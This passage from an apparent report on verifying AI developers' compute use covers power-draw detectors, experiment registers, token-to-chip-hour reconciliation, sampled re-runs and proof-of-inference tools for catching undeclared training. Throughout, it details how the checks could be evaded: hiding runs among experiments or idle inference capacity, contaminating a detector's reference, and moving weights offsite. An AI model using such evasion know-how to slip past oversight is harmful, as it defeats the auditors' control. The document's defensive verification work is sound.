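The detector is also only as good as its reference, the set of recordings that defines permitted work. Kimpson used one part of the reference to teach the detector what permitted work looks like and another to set the alarm threshold, and tested what happens when either part is wrong:

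| Reference | Result | Would the auditor notice? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | Caught 188 of 188 episodes | – |
| Idle time missing from both parts | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Yes |
| Idle time used to set the threshold but not to teach the detector | Missed all 188 episodes | No, because it raised no alarms on permitted work |
| Training present in either part | Could miss hidden training | No, for the same reason |

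When full fine-tuning (training that adjusts all the weights) made up only 7% of the recordings used to build the detector's reference, the detector flagged none of a separate full fine-tuning run. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the operator make the recordings and be sure that no training was running. They would also need recordings from several days, because with a reference from one short session, the detector wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of text generation on other days.

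An auditor can test for silent failures by running known training and checking that the detector flags it. The detector that missed all 188 episodes flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, so this test would have exposed it. But in another case, a threshold contaminated by a little training missed a hidden run while still flagging more than 99% of ordinary training. The test run therefore has to resemble permitted work as closely as hidden training might.

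This dependence on the reference is a serious limitation under a rule that permits some training. The developer of a theorem prover would declare its reinforcement-learning run, so the reference would have to include training. Kimpson's results suggest that the detector might then accept a forbidden agent's training as well. The agent's rollouts are a further difficulty because they are text generation, which is already permitted. Kimpson's recordings include no reinforcement learning, and neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp include it among the kinds of training they list.

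The method fits a declared pause in training much better. If a company says that for two weeks certain chips will only serve customers, any weight update on them during that time is undeclared. An alarm would still need investigation, because the detector responds to any unfamiliar work. It flagged non-AI programs and a run that calculated weight updates but discarded them.

One power meter for a whole facility would be much cheaper than a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a data centre's power draw and looks for the cycle of large training runs, which alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second. In the simulation, two readings a second were enough to detect this cycle. Other machinery with a similar cycle could trigger a false detection. The method may also miss reinforcement learning,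 since the example run, on 512 chips, would exchange results for a weight update only about once every five minutes.

The table compares the four studies.

| Study | Sensor | Undisguised training | Disguised training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters on nine models of chip | 98.2% accuracy, with disguised runs included | 43–87% detected in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on one H200 | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detected in three tests; 48–88% in a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
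| Kimpson | Current probe on one H200 | At least 99.9% of windows detected | At least 99.9% of windows detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility meter | At least 96% of five-minute windows detected | At least 87% of day-long runs detected |

The methods can't be ranked by these figures, because accuracy includes correct answers about permitted work while a detection rate covers only training, and because Kimpson's recordings leave out the disguise that both earlier studies found hardest to detect. Kimpson also tried Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on the new recordings. One labelled all prompt reading as training, and the other completely missed a hidden training run. Both studies used an H200 and the same type of probe, so a classifier that works well in one laboratory may not do so in another, even on very similar equipment.

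Disguising training also slowed it by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. In small-scale experiments for the facility-meter study, the most effective disguise needed 93% to 267% more compute to train a model equally well. Even when a sensor misses a disguised run, the extra chip-hours make the run harder to fit into the facility's balance.

### Every total needs a complete list of chips

All of these sources cover only the chips the auditor knows about. If the invented facility had 500 unlisted chips, they could provide 360,000 chip-hours a month, more than the unexplained remainder of 200,000. The balance would not change, because the unlisted chips would be missing from both total capacity and use.

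The auditor therefore must start with an inventory of every chip the developer owns or rents, including spares and chips away for repair. Serial numbers found on site should match records of purchases, deliveries and disposals. Baker and colleagues recommend inspecting sites for hidden power cables and unmetered generators, and checking power readings against the cooling equipment and heat output. They also note that employees of the developer and its suppliers may know about undeclared data centres.

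Electricity use is less helpful for finding an undeclared site. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and that other industrial sites draw similar amounts in patterns that look the same from outside. It recommends combining power data with satellite and aerial images. At a known site of this size, 500 extra chips would add about half a megawatt, which an auditor could easily mistake for normal variation in workload or cooling.

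### Processor time as a second check on agents

Developers usually give each agent rollout its own sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can run programs without affecting anything else. Sandboxes run mostly on ordinary processors rather than AI chips, so they leave a separate record that the auditor can compare with the recipe.

Suppose the example run's 16.4 million rollouts came from an agent that made 20 tool calls per rollout, each keeping one processor core busy for five seconds. The sandboxes would use about 455,000 core-hours. If the model were instead a theorem prover whose proofs each took one core ten seconds to check, checking them would use about 45,500 core-hours. A declared theorem-proving run that used ten times that much would need an explanation.

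Too little processor time would also be informative. A developer might declare a permitted coding tool and say that its AI chips spent many hours waiting for programs to finish. If the sandboxes were mostly idle, the chips must have been doing something else or waiting for another reason. Dean and Larsen's proposed ledger records only GPU-hours, so it would need an extra column for processor time.

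The sensor studies measured or simulated only AI chips, so they don't show how accurate a check on processor time would be. Processor time could mislead an auditor because permitted coding tools also need sandboxes, and because some developers use a language model to imitate a tool's responses, which moves the work back onto AI chips. Ordinary processors are also far more common than AI chips, and developers can rent them almost anywhere, so the auditor is unlikely to have a complete inventory of them. Low processor use at one site is therefore poor evidence that nobody trained an agent there, but it can still cast doubt on a declared recipe that involves heavy sandbox use.

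## Accounting for experiments, ablations and failed runs

An auditor with accurate measurements knows how many chip-hours a developer used, but many of those hours didn't go into training a finished model. Developers use some of them to work out how to train the model and lose others to training that goes wrong.

A trial run tests a setting or an idea, usually on a smaller model or for fewer steps than the real run. An ablation is a trial run that removes one component, such as part of the reward, to measure its effect. Some runs crash when a chip or network link fails, and developers abandon others because the model stops improving. A declared recipe leaves out all of these runs because it describes only the steps that produced the final weights.

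Short trials can together use more compute than the final run. Suppose the developer of the theorem prover is choosing five settings before the example run: the size of each weight update, the number of rollouts per problem, the length limit, the scoring rule and the mix of problems. It tries four options for each and runs every trial three times because results vary by chance, which makes 60 trials. If each trial lasts 200 steps, a tenth of the final run, and uses the same compute per step, it takes about 8,600 chip-hours at 5% generation utilization. All 60 take 515,000 chip-hours, six times the 85,800 for the final run.

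Crashes are easier to account for. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and anything else needed to resume. If the example run saves one every 100 steps, a crash loses 50 steps on average, or about 2,100 chip-hours. The auditor can calculate each loss from the time of the crash and the last checkpoint before it. But if the developer dislikes the results at step 1,500 and restarts from step 1,000 with new settings, it discards about 21,500 chip-hours, and whether the restart was necessary is a matter of judgement.

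### How much compute goes into experiments

Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, describe a small project in enough detail to see some of this. They adapted two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, to reason in Cantonese. Their four successful reinforcement-learning runs took 1,697 chip-hours. They also report "up to 2,472" for three failed attempts on the larger model, which could mean either of two things:

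| Reading of the 2,472 chip-hours | Failed attempts | Total | Share that the final recipes explain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total including failures | 775 | 2,472 | 69% |
| Failures alone | 2,472 | 4,169 | 41% |

An auditor would have to settle this before using the figure, since the choice changes the total by a factor of 1.7.

The 1,697 chip-hours also exclude some preparation. Before the last run on the larger model, Cheng and colleagues had the model attempt 13,225 candidate problems, mostly eight times each, and dropped the ones it always or never solved. This took about 97,000 rollouts. The training run had 300 steps of 192 rollouts, or 57,600. An auditor who counted only the rollouts in the training steps would therefore miss more than 60% of the total.

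In an earlier stage, when they trained the larger model on Cantonese text, they tried eight learning rates (which set the size of each weight update) and kept one. If all eight runs were equally long, the final recipe accounts for an eighth of that stage's chip time. They ran no such comparisons in post-training because they had too few chips. How much a developer experiments therefore depends partly on how many chips it can get.

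For large companies, the available figures are in dollars. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much three companies spent on the runs that directly produced their released models:

| Company and period | R&D compute | Final runs' share | Everything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
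| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. "Everything else" includes synthetic data, basic research, trials, failures and models the companies never released.

The OpenAI figures rest on several guesses. Epoch AI used press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. OpenAI also reportedly recorded $1 billion for research compute that year, as part of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it put actual research spending at $2 billion. If OpenAI spent only $1 billion, the final runs' share would be 12% instead of 9.6%. The press reports were based on documents that OpenAI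 showed investors in September 2024, so their figures include a forecast for the last quarter. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates "training" from "research".

The cost of the final runs is uncertain too. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days, or 86 million to 396 million chip-hours. For MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu mostly converted FLOP into dollars using an assumed utilization. Their main text gives 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, but the appendix gives 1% to 10%. Using the lower range would roughly triple the estimated cost of the same run. An auditor with access to the developer's job records could avoid most of these problems.

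The final runs' share of spending can also differ from their share of operations. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because of debugging, failed jobs and waiting between runs. If OpenAI's final runs reached 30% utilization and everything else reached 15%, the final runs would have accounted for about 18% of the operations but 9.6% of the spending. Spending is probably a better guide to chip-hours than to operations, as long as the company pays a similar price for each chip-hour.

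Anthropic's 2026 share-offering filing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, is a more recent source, but it gives no figure for experiments because the company treats its compute as one shared resource and does not disclose how it decides the split between uses. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its model, Claude.

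CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that an amended filing put Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of the year. That implies almost $10 billion in the third quarter, about half of it for short-term capacity, which costs much more than capacity under Anthropic's long contracts. An auditor who converted that quarter's spending into chip-hours at the long-contract price would overestimate Anthropic's chip-hours.

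If these companies are typical, the invented facility in the opening section used unrealistically little compute for experiments. It used 3.4 million chip-hours for declared training and 700,000 for experiments. If only 9.6% of that total had gone to final runs, as at OpenAI, 3.7 million chip-hours would have gone to everything else. Three secret runs of a million chip-hours each could be hidden in that category without changing the facility's unexplained remainder of 200,000 chip-hours.

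### Why the auditor can't calculate an expected total

The auditor can calculate the expected compute for any single trial from its recipe, just as for a final run. But they can't calculate how many trials the developer should have needed, because that depends on which ideas work, and the developer runs the trials to find that out. One team might find good settings on its fifth attempt and another on its fiftieth.

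The experiments also vary widely. Some compare datasets, while others test whether new software runs faster and produce no useful model. A few projects consist entirely of experiments. For example, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* studies how results change with compute.

This makes experiments an obvious place to hide forbidden training. A developer could label a secret run as an experiment, record it as a failure, or spread it over several entries. Training an agent for as long as the example run would use about as many chip-hours as ten of the theorem prover's 60 trials, and nobody could show from the total alone that 50 trials would have been enough.

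### A register of runs

The auditor can require the developer to register each run before it starts. Each entry would list the question the run is meant to answer, the starting checkpoint, the tasks, the scoring code, the type of chip and the most chip-hours the run may use. The developer could send the auditor a cryptographic commitment to each entry, so that the auditor could detect later changes. The auditor would then compare the register with the job scheduler's records and ask about any job without an entry.

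The register stops a developer from waiting to see what a run produces before deciding what to call it. It also gives the auditor specific claims to test. For example, if an entry names specific scoring code, re-running part of the job with that code should reproduce the recorded rewards.

A developer can still write a false entry in advance. It can also register plausible runs that it never intends to start, then use those entries to disguise other runs. Entries should therefore expire, and the auditor should track how many go unused.

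Honest researchers often change their plans within hours. If each change needs new paperwork, they will start writing entries such as "reward tuning", which could cover almost anything. It would be better to let them amend their plans, with a time and a reason for each change, and to look more closely at runs whose tasks changed or that used far more compute than planned.

### Sampling by chip-hours

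A large developer may run thousands of experiments a month, too many for an auditor to examine one by one. If the auditor picked jobs at random, most would be tiny. In a month with 2,000 jobs, a random sample of 23 would have about a 1% chance of including a given secret run.

Weighting each job by its chip-hours, as Dean and Larsen propose for their sample of projects, works much better. It is like picking a random chip-hour and examining the job that used it. The table shows how many draws would give a 95% chance of selecting a secret run of 85,800 chip-hours, using the same calculation as for their sample.

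| Chip-hours in the category | Secret run's share | Draws needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 700,000 | 12.3% | 23 |
| 3.7 million | 2.3% | 128 |

The auditor must still recognise what a selected run was for. Suppose they have a 50% chance of recognising a disguised run. If the secret training is a single job, selecting it again probably won't help, so the overall chance of detection stays near 50% however many selections the auditor makes. Splitting the training into many jobs with different disguises could make it easier to detect, because each new job selected gives the auditor another chance to recognise it.

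For each selected run, the auditor would read the scoring code, test the saved weights and re-run part of the work, which is possible only if the developer kept the records. A job that crashed in its first minutes may innocently have left no checkpoint, but a developer could also delete the results of a successful run and claim that it crashed. The auditor can require a checkpoint after every few hundred chip-hours, so that a long run with nothing saved is suspicious in itself. Power readings may also help, because chips that sat idle after a crash should have drawn much less power than chips that kept training.

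### Comparison with past ratios

Checking whether a developer's ratio of experiments to final runs looks normal could miss large secret runs. In Denain and Wu's estimates, the companies spent between 3.4 and 9.4 times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs. For a developer with 400,000 chip-hours of final runs, that range would allow between 1.4 million and 3.8 million chip-hours for everything else. The difference of 2.4 million is more than enough for two secret runs of a million chip-hours each.

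The ratio may also depend heavily on a single product. Denain and Wu attribute about 40% of MiniMax's final-run compute to one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost they put between $5 million and $51 million. They estimate that without the Hailuo models, final runs would be about 12% of MiniMax's R&D compute, down from 22.6%. They call the 12% a lower bound because they could not remove the cost of Hailuo experiments from the R&D total.

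A company's own history is a better comparison than another company's, but it can go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though its overall compute budget was growing. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use rose from at least 52% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 to at least 66% a year later. A pause like OpenAI's in August 2026 would distort the ratio even more, because large runs stop while smaller ones continue.

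A developer could also run unnecessary experiments during the first few audits to establish a high ratio, then later replace them with secret training. An unusual ratio can help the auditor decide where to sample, but a normal one provides very little assurance.

### Tracing checkpoints

A secret run is of little use to a developer that doesn't keep the weights, so the auditor can ask what happened to each experiment's checkpoints. The developer would record which checkpoint each run started from and which ones it saved. If a product was built from a supposed experiment's checkpoint, the experiment belongs in that product's recipe. If ten small trials each continue from the one before, the auditor should treat them as one run.

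The auditor can test a link in the tree by loading the earlier checkpoint, repeating a few training steps and comparing the results. They can also check which weights the developer loaded onto the chips that serve customers or run its internal agents.

But the family tree has to include merges, as well as distillation, because a list of training runs alone would miss some of a model's ancestors. Cheng and colleagues gave their Cantonese models the ability to follow instructions without training them to do so. They subtracted the weights of an original Qwen3 model from those of its instruction-following version, and added the difference to their own models' weights. Their cost table lists this step at zero chip-hours. A developer could use a similar merge to move an ability out of an "experiment" and into another model, and a record of chip use would probably not show it.

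Tracing can't show what happens to a copy of the weights after it leaves the building. A developer could save the weights from an experiment, mark the run as a failure and use the copy at a site the auditor doesn't know about.

### Caps and their cost to research

A cap on the total compute for experiments, ablations and failed runs limits how much secret training could be hidden among them, even if the auditor can't tell what any of them were for. If the smallest significant run needs a million chip-hours, a cap of 700,000 a month prevents a developer from hiding one within a single month, but not from spreading it over two. To exclude an agent the size of the example run, the cap would have to be below 85,800 chip-hours, which would also prevent five-sixths of the theorem prover's trials.

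Tying the cap to final runs would cause other problems. If developers could use five times as much compute for experiments as for final runs, MiniMax would have stayed within the limit, but OpenAI and Z.ai would have exceeded it. A developer could also raise its allowance by making its final run longer than necessary.

It seems more useful to cap the compute behind each experimental model, counting every run in its chain of checkpoints since the declared starting model. With a limit of 20,000 chip-hours, all 60 of the theorem prover's trials could go ahead, but an agent that needed 85,800 would exceed the limit. A developer that wanted to continue past it would submit a full recipe, and the auditor would check the run like any other declared training. The cap depends on an accurate record of which models each model came from, so an unrecorded merge or a hidden copy could defeat it. Compute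 lost to crashes should be recorded separately, because otherwise a month of faulty hardware would use up the developer's research allowance.

These checks place different burdens on the developer and the auditor. If each register entry takes 15 minutes, the 60 trials would need 15 hours of staff time, and software could fill in much of each entry from the job's settings. Re-running 5% of each of 23 selected trials would take about 9,900 chip-hours, or 1.4% of the 700,000 in the category. Expert time is the larger burden. If a reviewer needs two days to understand each experiment, 23 draws would occupy about two people full-time every month, and 128 draws about twelve.

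Secrecy may be an even greater concern for companies. Denain and Wu point out that if most R&D spending goes on exploration, a competitor that learns what worked could reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. A register of experiments would come close to listing what worked, along with the failures that competitors would otherwise have to repeat. Cryptographic commitments would let the developer keep the entries private and open only the ones the auditor selects, but the auditor would still see the most valuable parts of some projects.

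The rules can spare most everyday research by exempting small jobs. For example, jobs under 100 chip-hours could share a monthly allowance of 50,000 chip-hours without register entries. A developer who misused the whole allowance still couldn't train an agent with as much compute as the example run in one month. It could in two months, so the software would still have to record which checkpoint each small job started from.

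## Checking that inference capacity served customers and did not generate rollouts

A developer can hide undeclared training in inference at least as well as in experiments, and in the invented facility inference uses 2.3 million chip-hours a month, compared with 700,000 for experiments. The developer can use the same chips and software to generate rollouts and to serve customers, so a log entry labelled "inference" doesn't show which job the chip was doing.

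### How rollouts differ from answers to customers

The auditor has to look at what happens before and after the model writes the text.

| Feature | Answering a customer | Generating rollouts | Where the auditor can look |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | A released model | The version in training | Fingerprint of the weights on each server |
| Origin of the prompt | A customer's account | A list of training tasks | Network traffic and account records |
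| Destination of the output | The customer | Storage or the training chips | Network traffic |
| Score | Usually none | A reward for each rollout | Records of scoring programs and judge models |
| Weight updates | Every few weeks or months | Often after every step | Times when each server loaded new weights |

Weight updates are probably the most visible difference between serving customers and generating rollouts. In the example run, a step takes about five minutes on 512 chips, and the generating chips then need a new copy of the theorem prover's 60 GB of weights. If servers that supposedly answered customers loaded 60 GB every five minutes, the developer would have to explain why. The absence of such loads is weaker evidence that the servers only answered customers, because a developer can generate a large batch of rollouts from one version of the weights and train on them later.

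The model version may be the easiest feature to prove. The workshop report *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving it as technically feasible with current methods and commercially useful, partly because developers want to know whether anyone has tampered with a model they are serving.

The other signs are more ambiguous. Safety monitors also judge customers' conversations, and some developers later train on those conversations. The company's own use of its models is even harder to classify. When a coding agent fixes a bug for an employee, it receives a task, uses tools and stops when the tests pass, much as it would in an agentic rollout. No customer pays for this work, so the auditor should list internal inference separately and ask which job each request belonged to.

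### Reconciling tokens with chip-hours

To test the customer-serving part of the inference line, the auditor starts with the tokens customers sent and received, and works out how many chip-hours they needed:

1. Count the tokens in the network traffic and compare the total with billing records.
2. Measure the chip time per token by running typical requests on the same chips and software.
3. Multiply the two, and add the compute for safety monitoring.
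4. Add the idle capacity that the developer held for busy hours.
5. Subtract the result from the chip-hours of the whole inference fleet.

Suppose the facility reserves 3,200 chips for customers, which gives 2,304,000 chip-hours in a 720-hour month. Customers sent 10.8 trillion tokens and received 3.24 trillion. In a benchmark, each chip processes 6,000 input tokens per second or generates 1,000 output tokens per second. Generation is slower because it uses little of a chip's arithmetic capacity. Monitoring adds 20%. The busiest hour needs 30% more chips than the average hour, and the developer keeps a further 5% as spares.

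| Item | Chip-hours |
| --- | --- |
| Reading customers' tokens | 500,000 |
| Writing answers | 900,000 |
| Safety monitoring | 280,000 |
| Idle capacity for busy hours and breakdowns | 613,200 |
| Unexplained | 10,800 |
| Total | 2,304,000 |

The unexplained part is under 0.5% of the fleet's capacity, but the time listed as idle is a much larger concern. The pattern of demand explains why the developer needs these chips, but it doesn't show what they did in quiet hours. If they were generating rollouts or training, those 613,200 chip-hours would be enough for seven runs like the example.

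The auditor should therefore repeat the calculation hour by hour. When traffic falls to 60% of its average, customers and monitoring need about 1,400 chips, so the other 1,800 should be idle. A power meter can help check this, but based on Kimpson and colleagues' single-chip measurements, uncertainty about idle energy could in the worst case conceal work equal to about a quarter of a chip's capacity. It would be safer to switch some chips off in quiet hours, or to give them declared jobs that the auditor can check. The auditor also has to make sure these hours aren't counted again under the facility's separate line for idle time.

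An error in the serving figures produces a larger error in the explained total, because monitoring and idle capacity are both calculated as percentages of serving. Each chip-hour of serving adds another 0.64 chip-hours of monitoring and idle time. If the chips could write 1,200 tokens per second instead of 1,000, writing would take 750,000 chip-hours, and the explained total would fall by about 246,000, almost enough for three runs like the example. Servers can also reuse stored results when a customer continues a long conversation, so the auditor should count reused input tokens separately, at fewer chip-hours per token.

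The token count needs outside evidence too. Payments from independent customers are better evidence than the developer's own usage meter, although free users leave no payments to check. If a fifth of the declared tokens served no customer, the explained total would fall by about 470,000 chip-hours, to 1.83 million. That drop is close to the half-million gap in the opening section.

### How much monitoring to allow

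The 20% allowance comes from OpenAI's estimate for its own monitoring, and an auditor should not apply it automatically to all customer traffic. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes and send possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators examine what the model did with its tools, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events.

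OpenAI requires this monitoring for tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations on its more capable models. In August 2026 it extended the requirement to all tool-using inference on Astra, a model it had not yet released. A customer's request for a cooking recipe might need much less checking. If only half the serving in the example needed full monitoring, the allowance would fall from 280,000 chip-hours to 140,000, and the difference would be enough for another run like the one in the example.

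The auditor can replace the flat percentage with the monitoring system's job records. If the system covers all tool-using reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's is supposed to, those records also give the auditor a second count of agentic rollouts to compare with the declared recipe.

### Re-running a random sample

Most of these records come from the developer. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how an inspector could test them while customers' data stays in the building. The commitments that protect the records from later edits come from devices on the network:

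1. The inspector's taps sit on the connections between groups of servers and the outside. They calculate a hash, the code that serves as the commitment, for all the traffic that passes.
2. The taps send only the hashes to the inspector. The developer stores the traffic, or keeps the means to reproduce it, with a list of which hashes belong to which request.
3. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random and demands the original data.
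4. The developer feeds the data into an isolated set of computers inside the facility. The developer, the inspector and a third party each trust a different one.
5. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, repeats the declared computation and compares the answers. The result leaves the room only if all the computers agree.

If the original data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the developer has failed the check. If the re-run gives a different answer, the developer may have declared the wrong model, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. The paper recommends that both sides agree in advance on how to investigate such cases, because an inspector who treated every fault as cheating would soon wreck the agreement.

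Re-running a model exactly is hard because chips round the results of their arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. The same model can therefore give slightly different results on different equipment. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced outputs exactly in software, without identical hardware and without slowing the original service. The inspector needs to know the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the developer divided the model between chips, and how many requests each chip handled together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. The demonstration used a model with 4 billion parameters, and the software that reproduced the outputs was not designed for speed.

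The number of checks can stay small even for a huge fleet. If 300 random checks all pass, the inspector can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the records are false, and 3,000 passing checks lower that limit to 0.1%. But a small share of requests can use a large share of the compute. If rollouts average 10,000 tokens and customer requests average 500, rollouts could make up 1% of requests but 17% of tokens.

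The inspector should therefore weight the sample by chip time, as with experiments. The example run's rollouts would take 54,600 chip-hours, or about 4% of the 1.4 million used for serving. If the developer had recorded the rollouts as answers to customers, 76 weighted draws would give a 95% chance of selecting at least one rollout.

If a selected rollout came from an undeclared version of the model, the declared version should fail to reproduce it. But a rollout from the released model would pass the re-run, so someone would have to read the prompt and judge its purpose. The MIRI paper suggests using AI inspectors for such judgements, but acknowledges open questions about how accurate they are and how easy they are to fool. It contrasts this with checking whether a model is on an approved list, which needs no judgement.

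The paper also predicts that totals, such as the share of compute used for training, would not be enough to prevent covert development, so it calls for evidence about every forward pass. This is a good reason not to rely on a token reconciliation alone. But sampling tests only traffic that crossed a tap, so it provides no evidence about chips whose work stayed inside the monitored group.

The MIRI paper proposes resource accounting. A re-run can show how many requests the servers handled together and how they shared the work, which the inspector can use to estimate how busy the hardware was. This would give a figure for chip time per token that doesn't depend on a benchmark the developer arranged. The paper only outlines this step and says others are still working on it.

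### Proving which model answered

Cryptography may eventually make the re-run unnecessary. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights, then attaches a proof to an answer. Anyone with the fingerprint, the prompt and the answer can check the proof on an ordinary processor. According to Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026), Anthropic suggests that auditors could use such proofs to check companies' commitments about how they use compute.

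Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports the main measurements:

| Measurement | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Proving speed on one H100 | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
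| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Preparation for each model | About 39 minutes, enough for roughly 16 million requests |
| Chip time compared with ordinary serving | About 72 times across runs, 94 times at the heaviest load |

If the same ratios held in the invented facility, proving every answer would take between 100 million and 130 million chip-hours, at least 14 times the site's entire capacity. But an auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample of answers after the developer has committed to its records. For the model Anthropic tested, proving 3,000 requests of 1,024 tokens would take one H100 about eight hours.

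Even much slower proofs could be useful in this way. The MIRI paper considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. It assumes the speed of zkLLM, an earlier system that took 803 seconds to prove one request to a 13-billion-parameter model. With 100 chips, or 0.05% of the fleet, the developer could prove about 11,000 requests a day, roughly one in 1.6 million. If all the proofs succeeded, the inspector could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests were false.

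Spreading secret rollouts over many months would not defeat this sampling. At a rate of one check per 1.6 million requests, about ten of the example run's 16.4 million rollouts would be sampled on average, whether the developer generated them in a week or a year. The checks would expose the rollouts only if the proofs for those requests failed, as they should if the rollouts came from an undeclared model.

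FlashProve itself is not ready for this work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), it handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and only mixture-of-experts models, and it proves the output of a version of the model that uses integer arithmetic and always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Ordinary services often use floating-point arithmetic and choose words partly at random, so their answers may differ from what the proof covers. Reinforcement learning usually needs this randomness because it compares different attempts at the same problem. The current prototype therefore could not check a declared run with 10,000-token rollouts, which would exceed its context limit and usually require random sampling.

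### What a proven answer leaves unproven

Proven answers set a lower bound on the developer's legitimate work, but the auditor also needs an upper bound on what the remaining chips could have done. If the developer proved every answer in the example, the proofs would account for the 1.4 million chip-hours of serving, assuming the benchmark was correct. They would not show whether the chips listed as idle were idle, or whether the monitoring took 280,000 chip-hours.

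A valid proof also doesn't show who wrote the prompt, where the answer went or whether anyone scored it. A released model can generate rollouts as well as answer customers, and the proofs would be equally valid for both. The proof doesn't identify the chips that did the work either. In the MIRI design, the inspector's record of network traffic would link each computation to particular hardware at a particular time, so the two methods could complement each other.

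To account for the remaining capacity, the auditor still has to compare the proven tokens with the fleet's chip-hours and find separate evidence for idle time. The proofs make that comparison more reliable because the developer can no longer attribute one model's answers to another.

### Whether to verify only inference

Some proposals would pause training for a time, which would avoid the difficulty of checking declared training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, defines inference-only verification as confirming that monitored chips run only inference from permitted models. The alternative, training verification, checks that training stays within agreed limits. Lui considers it arguably more technically demanding, but it would allow some training to continue.

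The main plan for starting with inference is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way. As Lui describes it, the plan would verify inference first and training later. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* reports that the plan would pause frontier development for a couple of years, and argues that existing models could support years of economic growth in the meantime.

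Inference-only verification suits a pause on AI training because any weight update on a monitored chip breaks the rule, so the auditor doesn't need to check a recipe. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down. Working tools would make the pause less disruptive by letting data centres turn back on for inference.

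Rollouts complicate the rule because generating them is inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes recomputing servers' outputs to cut the capacity for hidden messages below 0.01%. According to the paper, this would probably stop developers from sending out secret rollouts. It also proposes wiping servers' memory every few minutes to erase new checkpoints before they can spread. The paper's guess is that, without rapid AI-driven research, developing algorithms to work around such measures would take at least a year, if it is possible at all.

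In December 2026, Lui published an objection to putting all or most technical and political effort into inference-only verification, which Lui sees growing interest in prioritizing. Lui does not call inference-only verification useless or argue for going straight to training verification.

This caution seems right for a rule that permits a theorem prover and forbids a general agent. Inference-only verification offers no way to approve the theorem prover's training, so a government that had nothing else would have to ban that training or leave it unchecked. A facility with taps only for inference might also need new ones before it could resume declared training. According to the MIRI paper, taps for inference can surround groups of a few hundred chips, but taps for training must surround a much larger group, perhaps the whole cluster, or capture the far heavier traffic between chips.

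Work on inference would still be useful in either case, since a developer that trains models usually serves them too, and the auditor has to verify the compute used for each. Cankaya recommends in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* starting with a demonstration that adds taps to existing inference equipment. That is compatible with Lui's position, as long as research on verifying training also continues.

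## Training on customer interactions, where the rollouts are already paid for

Even if an auditor confirms that every chip-hour in the inference line served a real customer, they can miss part of a reinforcement-learning run, because customer sessions can also be rollouts. Suppose a customer asks a coding assistant to repair a program. The assistant reads some files, edits one and runs the tests, and the customer keeps the edit. The session then contains a task and an attempt, and the test results and the customer's decision can serve as the reward. The developer can save the session and train on it later like any other rollout.

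If a developer trained on customer interactions, its compute records would still be accurate. The chips generated each answer for a customer who wanted it, so the ledger correctly records that time as serving customers, and a cryptographic proof of which model answered would be valid. The auditor can only look for the training that comes afterwards, which usually takes much less compute than a whole run.

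### What is left of the example run

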